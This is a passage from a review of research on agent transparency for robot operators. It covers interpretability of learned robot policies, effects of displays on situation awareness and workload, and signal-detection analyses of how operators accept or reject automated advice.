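The vectors wᵢ stay the same, while the weights fᵢ(x) depend on what the robot sees and its instruction. Each vector makes certain words more likely, so the researchers could label it by those words. They found groups of vectors related to ideas such as "fast", "slow" and "up", although both models had been trained to produce only movements. They then set the weights of one group to a fixed high value and observed what changed.

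In simulation, with ten tasks and ten trials of each, the "fast" groups produced movements on average 28 per cent larger than the "slow" groups did. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm, with ten trials per condition. Strengthening "low" made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, but strengthening "high" made little difference. In the speed test, strengthening "slow" reduced the size of the movements the network proposed, while strengthening "fast" had hardly any effect. The arm itself never slowed down in that test, because it carried out only the unaltered movements. Strengthening random vectors did little in either test, which suggests that the labels are meaningful.

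This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the network's internal activity and the robot's movements changed. But it shows only that "slow" can affect speed, not why the robot slowed down on a particular occasion. To show an operator that reason, the software would have to detect the relevant activity as it happened and confirm that the robot would have behaved differently without it. Häon and colleagues also warn that the meaning of a vector can shift between models and tasks, and that one group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck"; an operator would need to respond to these two states in opposite ways.

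Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that simple programs called probes could use a VLA model's internal activity to identify what the instruction referred to, with over 99 per cent accuracy. It concludes that the fault occurs later, on the way to the action. A display that used such a probe could correctly report that the network had registered a fallen tree, even if the tree had no effect on the turn. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies a stronger test, called activation patching, to two recent VLA models. Researchers copy part of the internal activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes.

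### Does the operator need the true cause?

An approximate reason is arguably good enough if it helps the operator predict the robot. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and wishes without knowing anything about the neurons involved, and a summary like Hayes and Shah's could be useful in the same way. If it is right at 98 forks out of 100, the operator can use it to plan, and complete faithfulness would add little. Someone who holds this view should still test whether the explanations improve operators' predictions, rather than whether operators like them. Sado and colleagues cite a study by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped them.

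The opposing view is that a plausible but false reason is worse than none. In an invented example, the supply robot turns right 50 times, 40 times because of a real obstacle and ten times because of a shadow, and its screen always shows "tall object". An operator who believes the message will accept all ten mistakes. Without a message, the same operator might look at the camera picture and catch seven of them, though an operator with no time to look would catch none with or without the message. The danger is realistic because people tend to accept advice too readily. An IEEE standard on transparency also requires the information to be honest.

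Which view is right depends on what the operator uses the reason for. An operator deciding whether to leave the robot alone for a minute needs only a good prediction of what it will do, but one deciding whether to overrule it needs to know what caused its choice. The operator who knew that a temperature sensor read 15 degrees too high could safely send the robot back to route A only if that reading had caused it to choose route B. A summary of past behaviour also tends to fail in unusual conditions, which is when an operator is most likely to consider overruling the robot.

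Until a learned model's stated reasons have passed tests like those above, the robot's screen should present them as less certain than a planner's. For example, it could show "Turning right; usually means a tall object" instead of "turning right because of a tall object", with a picture of the left-hand track so the operator can check. A better design would use a planner to choose the route and the learned network only to steer along it. The robot could then report why it went right at the fork, even if nobody could explain each movement of its wheels.

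## Does more transparency improve operators' awareness, and does it add to their workload?

Showing the true reason for a detour on the supply robot's screen should help the operator understand it. But reading the reason takes attention that could have gone to the camera picture or to another robot, so the operator might end up knowing less overall. To review the evidence, Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments, published between 2000 and the start of 2021, that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Of the 1,714 records the search returned, only 17 experimental papers qualified, the oldest from 2014.

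Nine of the 17 studies were military, and only one was classed as robotics. Eight based their displays on the SAT model, and one used Lyons's model. In every study, the more transparent display added information to the less transparent one.

Of the nine papers that measured situation awareness, five found that transparency improved it and four found no effect. Two of the five came from one team, which worked on uncrewed aircraft. A third found better comprehension and projection but gave no overall result, and the other two found an improvement with one display or measuring instrument but not with another. No paper reported that transparency reduced awareness, and only two reported that it raised workload.

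Van de Merwe and colleagues also sorted the papers by what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Papers | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better judgments, sometimes slower |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Better in three, at least in part | Lower in three, higher in one | Mostly better |
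| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

They conclude that transparency shows promise for the first two tasks, without adding to workload, and that its effect on people who only monitor is unclear. The second task most resembles the supply robot operator's, but its good results come from only two teams, one studying uncrewed aircraft and the other nuclear plants.

The supervision paper that found higher workload also tested whether it helps for a robot to state its purpose. Participants watched a simple robot follow a track and put it back whenever it strayed. In one version the robot reported what it had detected and which way it was turning. In another it added the purpose, "in order to avoid a collision". The addition made no difference to awareness or performance. Workload rose mainly in ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra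 reading. People already know why a robot turns away from an obstacle, so this is a poor test of whether projections help. It does suggest that operators notice when a message is longer, even if it is no more informative.

The review counts findings, like the one by Wallkötter and colleagues, because many of the papers reported too few statistics to combine. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve papers used participants without expertise in the task, mostly students or local residents. Only four used experts, who were car drivers in two papers, airline pilots in one and nuclear operators in another.

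### The robotic mule

Several of these experiments used the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule. The earliest is reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015). Forty-five students, in three groups of 15, watched the mule's icon move along a route. The first group saw only the current state of its resources, such as its battery. The second also saw zones on the map that would help or harm it, and the third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. The experimenters stopped the mule repeatedly to ask the students questions.

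| Average score | Current state | Zones added | Predictions and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| What type of hazard did it last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did its resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

Boyce and colleagues report no significant difference in awareness between any two groups. They compared all three groups only on the questions in the first row, because it seemed unfair to ask the first group about hazards that its display didn't show. But operators need to know why a robot's resources are falling, and the second and third groups usually did. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that people shown the hazards can answer questions about them and know about as much about everything else as people who weren't shown them.

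The study by Boyce and colleagues can't show whether predictions help, because none of its eight questions was directly about what would happen next. The third group did no better than the second on the questions both groups answered. When asked which part of the display was useful, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the current state, and nobody named the predictions.

The lack of a significant difference in workload is also weak evidence that workload didn't rise. The third group rated its workload about three points higher than the first, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 17 points. An experiment would need more than 400 people per group to detect a difference that small reliably. With 15 per group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Many studies in this field are about as small, so their failure to find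 a rise in workload doesn't show that there was none.

Later mule experiments included questions about the future, and showing predictions helped more. In one of them, as Bhaskara describes it, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved awareness, but not when the display also included uncertainty. In another, the second row of icons, which showed the evidence behind the mule's main reason, did not improve awareness. Eye-tracking in one experiment showed that each look at the display lasted longer when it held more information. This is the review's other case of raised workload.

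The model's developers describe this work more confidently. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) write that task performance "consistently" improved as the agents became more transparent across the mule and IMPACT experiments. This overstates the mule results, because participants also had to look out for threats around the squad, and van de Merwe and colleagues found little evidence that a more transparent mule helped them spot any.

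### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. These operators have far more training than the students, and their plants already contain a great deal of automation.

The first two experiments concerned automation of single components, such as a controller that runs one piece of equipment. In an ordinary control room, operators may have to infer from the plant's readings that the controller has acted. The transparent displays showed its activity next to the component, and operators could also use dedicated displays and spoken messages. With these aids, operators in both experiments responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals and rated the task as less complex.

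The operators' own ratings of awareness (on SART) improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken messages gave the cause of a failure rather than just naming the failed equipment. This is some of the better evidence for including reasons (Level 2 of the SAT model), since the operators were professionals and both kinds of message reported the same event.

In the third experiment, a software agent carried out the cold start-up of the whole plant while operators monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, alerts, upcoming actions and past actions. Without them, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The extra displays improved neither awareness nor workload, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often.

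Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant together, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This seems plausible, but the third experiment differed from the first two in several ways: the automation controlled the whole plant, its information was on separate screens, and the experimenters used a different measure of awareness. The first two experiments also had some dedicated displays, so separation alone can't fully explain the result. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending transparency from components to agents.

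The supply robot is an agent in this sense because it carries out a whole journey. Its operator also has to watch both the robot and the track. A panel about the robot's reasoning could distract the operator from the camera picture just as someone walks into view.

### Ship navigators

Ships are a closer parallel, because a ship moves among other traffic and may leave its supervisor little time. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted the output of a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and grounding. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

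Navigators' awareness improved with transparency, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic worsened almost every measure, including awareness, workload and the time navigators needed to understand the system. The exception was that, with the more transparent displays, they understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. Showing the system's reasons therefore seems most useful when a situation is too complicated for people to work them out unaided.

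When the display showed the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it planned to do. They didn't rate the work as harder, perhaps only because they could take as long as they needed. Workload ratings alone would not have revealed this delay, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful in time-critical applications.

According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they needed to know, and then developed the displays in workshops with five. Few of the military displays were based on this kind of study of their intended users' work, so the choice of information may have contributed as much to the good result as the amount did.

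### A recent experiment with pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, appear to have found the opposite. They tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on a desktop program with four cockpit-like tasks, such as answering the radio and balancing fuel tanks. When software estimated that a pilot was overloaded, it either suggested automating one of the tasks or took the task over itself. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act. In the other half, pilots saw only the switches that showed which tasks were automated.

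Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and impaired comprehension and projection, and they recommend leaving such information off by default. The averages they report only partly support these conclusions. The figures below combine sessions with suggested takeovers and sessions with forced ones.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
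| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Comprehension was indeed lower with the panel, but projection more than doubled, and pilots rated their workload the same with or without it. The claim about workload is based largely on multitasking efficiency, which Vogl and colleagues reversed so that higher numbers meant more workload. On the original scale, pilots with the panel were more efficient. Unless the published averages contain a mistake, the conclusion gets the direction of the effects on projection and multitasking efficiency wrong, so it isn't a good reason for designers to remove information.

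Even the gain in projection may have little to do with understanding the automation, because one of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the program's next request for a workload rating.

How the software took over tasks had a clearer effect on comprehension, which averaged 0.84 when pilots decided whether to accept a takeover and 0.64 when the software imposed it. One comprehension question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and a pilot who has accepted a takeover is likely to remember it. This suggests that the supply robot's operator could be more aware of a detour if asked to approve it than if they only had to read a message about it, but the robot would need time to wait for an answer.

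### What happens when researchers combine the experiments

A meta-analysis combines effect sizes from several studies, so it can detect a small benefit that each study alone would miss. In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) set out to measure the benefits of transparency for use in models of human performance. Later researchers cite the paper, along with narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or raising the workload they report.

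Rajabiyazdi is less positive in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. After combining ten studies, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could still have an effect. If it improves performance a lot in some settings and worsens it in others, the average will be uncertain even when calculated carefully.

The two analyses may also be compatible, because using advice accurately is only one kind of task performance. Either way, an average would be of limited use to a designer. Some displays in the nuclear experiments helped operators and others hindered them, so the moderate benefit found by averaging would not describe either group.

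### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure awareness. In one experiment in the review, participants evaluated plans for a mission with helicopters and uncrewed aircraft. Their awareness improved according to SAGAT, which tests what they know, but not according to SART, which asks them to rate themselves. Similarly, the panel in Vogl and colleagues' study changed pilots' SAGAT scores but none of their SART ratings. Like Endsley, Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that SART measures confidence more than awareness.

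Because the SART score falls as demand rises, a display that makes a task less demanding raises the score even if operators understand the situation no better. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most favourable results for transparency. Twenty-two undergraduates supervised two software agents, one that recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions and one that kept vessels on course. When the agents showed their reasoning, the average SART score rose from 17.5 to 22.6 and workload fell from 42 to 36. Some of the rise in SART may reflect the lower workload rather than better awareness.

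Accuracy also rose, from about 75 to 82 per cent, which can't be an effect of the rating scale. But the reasoning display also did some of the participants' work. Everyone saw the formulas for scoring the vehicles, but only the more transparent version showed the results, which a calculator could have provided without revealing anything about the agent. For the vessels, that version analysed the abnormal readings to help with the diagnosis.

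An experimenter could find out whether the information or the help was responsible by giving a third group the same calculations from a source unconnected with the agent. The effects of information and layout could be separated in a similar way, by comparing a version of the supply robot's screen that puts the reason beside the robot's marker on the map with one that puts the same words in a separate panel. The experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review all compared less information with more, so they could not separate these effects, and benefits attributed to transparency may have come from good layout.

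In a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 students, monitoring two agents at once instead of one raised workload by 8.5 points. Showing the agents' reasoning lowered workload by 5.6 points in the other experiment, about two thirds as much. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that a helpful display could offset some of the workload added by another robot.

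Students also differ from professionals in ways that could raise or lower the measured benefit of transparency. A student doesn't know how the agent normally behaves, so an explanation may teach them a lot, while an expert may have guessed the reason already. But an expert can spot a flaw in a reason that a student would just accept. Professionals may not be able to do either if the task is unfamiliar. Vogl and colleagues' pilots had thousands of flight hours, but they needed training before using the study's program because it was new to them.

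### Which claims hold up for robots

The safest claim is that showing operators relevant information usually helps them answer questions about it. Moderate evidence suggests that reasons help people understand an agent in complicated situations and that predictions help them anticipate what it will do. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that a more transparent agent makes its operator more aware of the whole situation, because people watching the mule spotted few if any more threats, and the nuclear operators with extra displays missed more deviations.

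Most workload ratings show no increase with transparency, but many of the experiments were too small to detect a modest one, and ratings don't include the time people spend reading. At the fork, time matters more than effort. If a reason takes four seconds to read and understand, the robot travels eight metres in that time, and the operator has 16 of the 20 seconds left. If all three of the operator's robots report problems at once, reading takes 12 seconds. Before adding a reason, a designer should therefore measure how long trained operators take to understand it, as well as asking them afterwards how hard they worked.

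Navigators also know the international rules for avoiding collisions, so a reason such as "giving way to the vessel on the right" refers to something they have practised for years. Nuclear operators have written procedures to compare an agent's actions with. The supply robot's operator has no such rules for tall grass, so has to judge the reason itself as well as whether the robot has followed it correctly, and would probably benefit less from the same amount of text. The advice to put information next to the thing it describes, and to give the cause of a failure as well as its location, depends less on such rules and probably applies to the supply robot too.

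Simulated failures are also more frequent than real ones, and participants expect them. Evidence from real work is scarce. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* notes that researchers have published definitions, models and experiments but little about the experience of real crews, and treats the two crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency. In both, software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The crashes are strong evidence against hiding from a crew what the automation is doing and why, but they don't show whether adding another panel would help when a robot already reports its status and reasons.

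## Do operators make better decisions when the agent shows its reasons?

Endsley stresses that awareness and the decision that follows it are separate. An operator who can answer every question about a robot may still let it drive onto an embankment, so researchers have to test decisions directly. They give people an agent whose advice is sometimes wrong and count how often people follow the advice. In most of these experiments, people who see more of the agent's reasons accept good advice more often, but they are seldom better at rejecting bad advice.

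### Four outcomes and a fifth

Suppose the supply robot proposes the right-hand track and waits for the operator to accept or reject it. The proposal may be correct or incorrect. Chen and colleagues (2014) match the possible outcomes with terms from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people distinguish a faint signal from background noise.

| The agent's proposal | What the operator does | Kind of use | Signal detection term |
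|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Rejects it | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Rejects it and chooses correctly | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Rejects it and makes a different mistake | Error | Error |

Good advice is the signal here, so an operator who accepts bad advice has detected a signal that isn't there. This error is called a "false alarm", which is a confusing name because no alarm sounds.

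In the last row, the operator sees that the detour is a mistake but sends the robot down a third track that is under water. Most experiments can't produce this outcome because they offer only a Plan A and a Plan B, one of which is right, so rejecting a wrong Plan A means choosing the right plan. An operator at the fork who rejects the robot's plan still has to find a better one, so these experiments probably make rejecting bad advice look more useful than it is.

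The table also doesn't show how the operator reached the decision. Chen and colleagues use "reliance" for how much an operator depends on the agent instead of consulting other sources, and "compliance" for whether the operator follows its advice. An operator who checks the camera and the weather report before agreeing shows low reliance and high compliance. If the robot is right, this operator and one who pressed "accept" without checking both score a hit.

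### Sensitivity and bias

The hit rate, H, is the share of right proposals that the operator accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong proposals that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. Neither rate means much without the other, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. Researchers therefore combine them into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

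c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells good advice from bad, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, measures whether the operator tends to accept or reject advice. It is zero when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, and negative when the operator tends to accept.

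Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time and an operator judges 1,000 of its proposals. The false-alarm rates below are invented, but the hit rates come from the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which people saw either little or much of the software's reasoning.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate (invented) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
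| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Bias, c | −0.33 | −0.52 |
| Right proposals accepted | 704 of 800 | 736 of 800 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 140 of 200 | 128 of 200 |
| Correct decisions | 84.4% | 86.4% |

With high transparency, the operator makes more correct decisions but catches 12 fewer of the agent's errors. The operator's sensitivity hardly changes. A change in bias alone would have raised accuracy to about 85.8 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the gain comes from the operator agreeing with the agent more readily.

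Agreeing with the agent even more often would raise accuracy further. An operator with a sensitivity of 1.76 reaches a maximum accuracy of about 86.9 per cent at a bias of −0.79, while catching only 54 per cent of the agent's errors. Because an operator who maximises accuracy will miss many errors, a bias towards agreeing with a reliable agent is not, on its own, evidence of carelessness.

Comparing displays by overall accuracy assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In the example, high transparency prevents 32 wrong rejections but adds 12 wrong acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than 32/12, or about 2.7, times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If a wrong rejection delays the supplies by ten minutes and a wrong acceptance sends the robot down the embankment, the high-transparency display may well be worse despite its higher accuracy.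 Experimenters therefore need to report the rates of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately.

### The IMPACT experiments

Some of the most favourable results come from simulations of IMPACT, planning software for multiple uncrewed vehicles. College students reviewed an agent's recommended plans and decided which to use. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues compared a display of the plan alone with one that added reasons and one that also added projections and uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, students were best at both following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display. They took no longer with it and reported no more workload.

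Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other projections. Students again did best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to decide.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of showing reasons than they appear. All of Stowers's displays included the agent's reasons, so her experiment tested the effect of adding projections and uncertainty. Mercado's best display also added both to the reasons. A note that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed is unknown could help people reject a bad plan by showing which part might be wrong, while the agent's reason for choosing the plan may only make it sound sensible.

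Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), who also studied the management of several uncrewed vehicles, got the opposite result. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), greater transparency made Bhaskara's participants agree more with the agent, catch fewer errors and distinguish less well between good and bad advice.

### The convoy experiments

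Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that adding one reason to an agent's suggestions helped people catch its errors, but adding one more detail removed most of the benefit. Participants guided a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. RoboLeader, the go-between agent, suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Participants also had to watch for hostile targets and read messages from a commander, some of which gave them grounds for overruling the agent.

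Sixty people took part, 20 in each group.

| What RoboLeader's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| The suggested change | 3.25 |
| The change and its reason, such as "dense fog ahead" | 1.14 |
| The change, its reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour" | 2.65 |

The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with the commander's messages. Someone who knew that RoboLeader was trying to avoid fog could notice that the commander had just reported a clear road. The age of the report was harder to use. After an hour, the fog might have lifted or thickened, and participants had no way to tell which. Wright and colleagues attribute the poorer decisions to this ambiguity.

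The experimenters call accepting a wrong suggestion "complacent behaviour", which seems harsh. They had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so accepting a needless detour would have seemed a small mistake. Participants may also have read everything carefully and misunderstood it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an analysis of eye movements meant to distinguish complacency from incorrect processing of the information. The simulation also paused while participants decided, so an operator with 20 seconds left before reaching an embankment might get less out of the same message.

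In a second experiment, participants received information about the alternative route as well as the original one. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions, although the age of the report again seemed to make them less careful. Differences between people mattered more. When RoboLeader gave reasons, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency to complacency did better than the rest. This may mean that reasons are most useful to operators who can't compare the options themselves but have some separate information to check the reasons against.

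### The Western Australian experiments

A group centred on the University of Western Australia has used the same task in a series of experiments, which makes their results easier to compare. In each mission, participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles. Which vehicle is better depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Each mission gives these factors different weights, and conditions on the route, such as rain, change a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A. When the Recommender is wrong, it has left out one of the conditions or miscalculated its effect, for example by adding 10 minutes to the journey instead of 14.

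Participants who spot an error in the Recommender's graph of its calculations can't simply reject Plan A, because some errors are too small to change which vehicle is better.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave this task to 193 people. The Recommender was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for some participants and on 90 per cent for the others. Everyone saw the final scores it had calculated for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them. This tests the effect of showing reasons better than most studies do, because neither group had to calculate the scores themselves.

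Seeing the calculations raised the average hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Hit rates were lower for the less reliable software only when the calculations were not shown. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected people against disuse of the less reliable software.

The study's definition of a hit makes this conclusion less certain. Participants had to choose the right vehicle and correctly judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Some of the apparent disuse may therefore have come from participants who accepted good advice but wrongly suspected an error in the figures, a mistake the calculations would help them avoid.

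Transparency did not protect people against misuse. Participants who saw the calculations rejected 76 per cent of the wrong proposals from the less reliable software, but only 65 per cent of those from the more reliable software. Participants who did not see the calculations rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable software's wrong proposals. People seem to check a more reliable agent less, whether or not it shows its calculations. The figures for the more reliable software are rough because each person saw at most 12 missions with an error.

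In the 2024 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each completed 200 missions with software that was right 75 per cent of the time. One display showed only how the software had weighted the three factors, and the high-transparency display also showed its scores and calculations.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 72% | 73% |
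| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

The students' sensitivity clearly improved. If their bias had stayed the same, this would have raised their rejection of wrong proposals by about five percentage points. But they also became more willing to agree, which cancelled nearly all of that gain.

The practice missions provide a rough baseline for judging the advice. Before using the Recommender, the students completed 20 missions without advice and chose the right vehicle 83 per cent of the time, in about 14 seconds. With the Recommender, based on the rates in the table, they were correct 82.5 per cent of the time with low transparency and 86.5 per cent with high transparency. Advice with little reasoning therefore saved time but did not make the students more accurate. The advice may have helped even less than this, because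 the students had more practice by the time they received it.

### Letting operators choose how much they see

People may ignore reasons that appear automatically but read the ones they ask for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 by letting participants choose whether to see the fuller display in each mission.

In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a display. They picked the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions. Twelve students never picked it, and four always did. They chose it more often for missions they expected to be hard, but not significantly more often for those labelled high-risk, even though mistakes on those missions cost them more of their bonus. The second experiment had 88 other students and no preview or risk labels. They picked the fuller display on 43 per cent of missions, and 21 of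 them never used it.

Having a choice did not improve sensitivity in either experiment, and the fuller display did not significantly improve it when participants had no choice. In the first experiment, the fuller display made people agree more, with an average bias of −0.48 compared with −0.30 for the simpler display. When students could choose, their bias was −0.42.

In the second experiment, participants who began with the fuller display were no better at telling good advice from bad than those who began with the simpler one. In the last third of the session, however, participants using the fuller display did better than those using the simpler one. Perhaps people need practice before they can use a graph of the agent's calculations.

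Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two, because the results differed from their earlier ones. On average, the fuller display raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. It also made people agree with the agent more, and it did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. This is the best evidence that reasons help people decide in this task, particularly because the pool includes the disappointing results. But one group ran all six experiments with much the same task, so the average doesn't show that the benefit would carry over to the supply robot.

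### Why people agree more

The usual explanation for following wrong advice is automation bias, in which people use the advice as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It can lead to errors of omission, such as missing a wrong turn because the robot raised no alert, and errors of commission, such as accepting "tall object on left-hand track" while the camera shows grass.

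The term "automation bias" describes the behaviour better than it explains it. People may be saving effort. This fits the low demand for the fuller display in the 2025 experiments, where requesting it only meant more reading for participants. It would also explain why Gegoff and colleagues' participants caught fewer errors made by the more reliable software, since checking it seldom reveals a mistake.

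People may also treat a reason as another recommendation. The fuller display in the Western Australian task outlines in green the vehicle that the software rates better on each factor. When the software is wrong, a participant may see the wrong vehicle highlighted in several places. An experimenter could test this by removing the outlines and labels but leaving the calculations. If people then agreed with the software less but were just as sensitive, the highlighting would be the cause.

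Finally, agreeing with the agent more often may be sensible. In the 2024 study, a student with a sensitivity of 2.15 would have made the most correct decisions with a bias of about −0.51. The average with high transparency was −0.39, so students still agreed slightly less than they should have if all mistakes were equally bad. But a designer would be wrong to take their higher accuracy as proof that they will catch a rare and dangerous error.

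People may decide faster because they skip checking the agent's proposal or because a clear graph makes checking easier. To tell which, researchers would need to record what participants look at before they accept a wrong proposal.

### Trust

Trust often rises with transparency, as it did in both IMPACT experiments, one experiment with the robotic mule, and the pooled Western Australian results. Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 against treating higher trust as the aim, and the convoy experiment supports their warning. Participants who saw the reason without the age of the report made the fewest errors of misuse, yet reported less trust in RoboLeader than either of the other groups.

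People judge an agent's overall reliability fairly well even without much transparency. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.30 for the less reliable software and 3.14 for the more reliable version. Seeing the calculations did not significantly change trust. In the 2024 study, which held the software's reliability constant, the fuller display raised trust from 2.41 to 2.60.

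A trust questionnaire given after 100 missions can't show whether someone trusted the agent on the right ones. The operator at the fork needs to trust the robot when a tree blocks the track and doubt it when the obstacle is grass. The average trust rating could stay the same as operators got better at telling these cases apart, or rise as they got worse. Sensitivity measures this ability better, though it covers only what people did, not how they felt.

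### Attempts to make people catch more errors

Researchers have also tried telling operators how confident the agent is. Half of the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 study saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. They used the labels, rejecting 74 per cent of wrong proposals when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64 per cent when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more correct proposals when it was less confident, so their sensitivity did not improve. The labels also did not help them make better use of the Recommender's calculations.

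Confidence information had worked better in a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. This was probably because, as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the pilots' low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so they could do well by rejecting all of it. In the vehicle task, even the less confident advice was right 60 per cent of the time, so students would have done better by always following it than by always rejecting it. A confidence label can change an operator's default answer only if the advice is sometimes more likely to be wrong than right. Otherwise, it mainly shows operators when to check the advice themselves.

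Raising the penalty for mistakes has had mixed results. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, people checked the advice more and rejected more of the wrong proposals when the penalty was higher, but the same method had no effect when Tatasciore and colleagues used it in 2025. They also report that transparency did not appear to offset the harm that time pressure or a second task does to people's use of advice, and the supply robot's operator faces both.

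None of these remedies makes an error easier to see. When the Recommender fails to account for rain, the only sign in its graph is the absence of a symbol, which operators can easily miss unless they check for it. At the fork, a live picture beside the words "tall object" would make a mistake easier to see, if the camera works. Software can't flag everything it leaves out, because it would first have to detect the omission.

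To test whether the picture helps, an experimenter has to include wrong detours and count how many of them operators reject. If the robot errs on one detour in 100, an operator would have to judge 2,000 detours to encounter 20 errors. Experimenters therefore make the agent wrong far more often than a good robot would be, as all these studies did. People check an unreliable agent more, so operators in these experiments probably reject more wrong detours than an operator who has watched the robot complete 300 journeys without a fault.

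## What do standards and laws require a robot to show its operator?

Experiments can show which displays help an operator, but manufacturers may not build those displays unless a buyer, a standard or a law requires them. Standards and laws must be worded so that an inspector can apply them to a finished robot. An inspector can easily check that a robot has a button for asking why it turned right, but would find it much harder to check that an operator with 20 seconds left would press the button and understand the answer.

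### IEEE 7001

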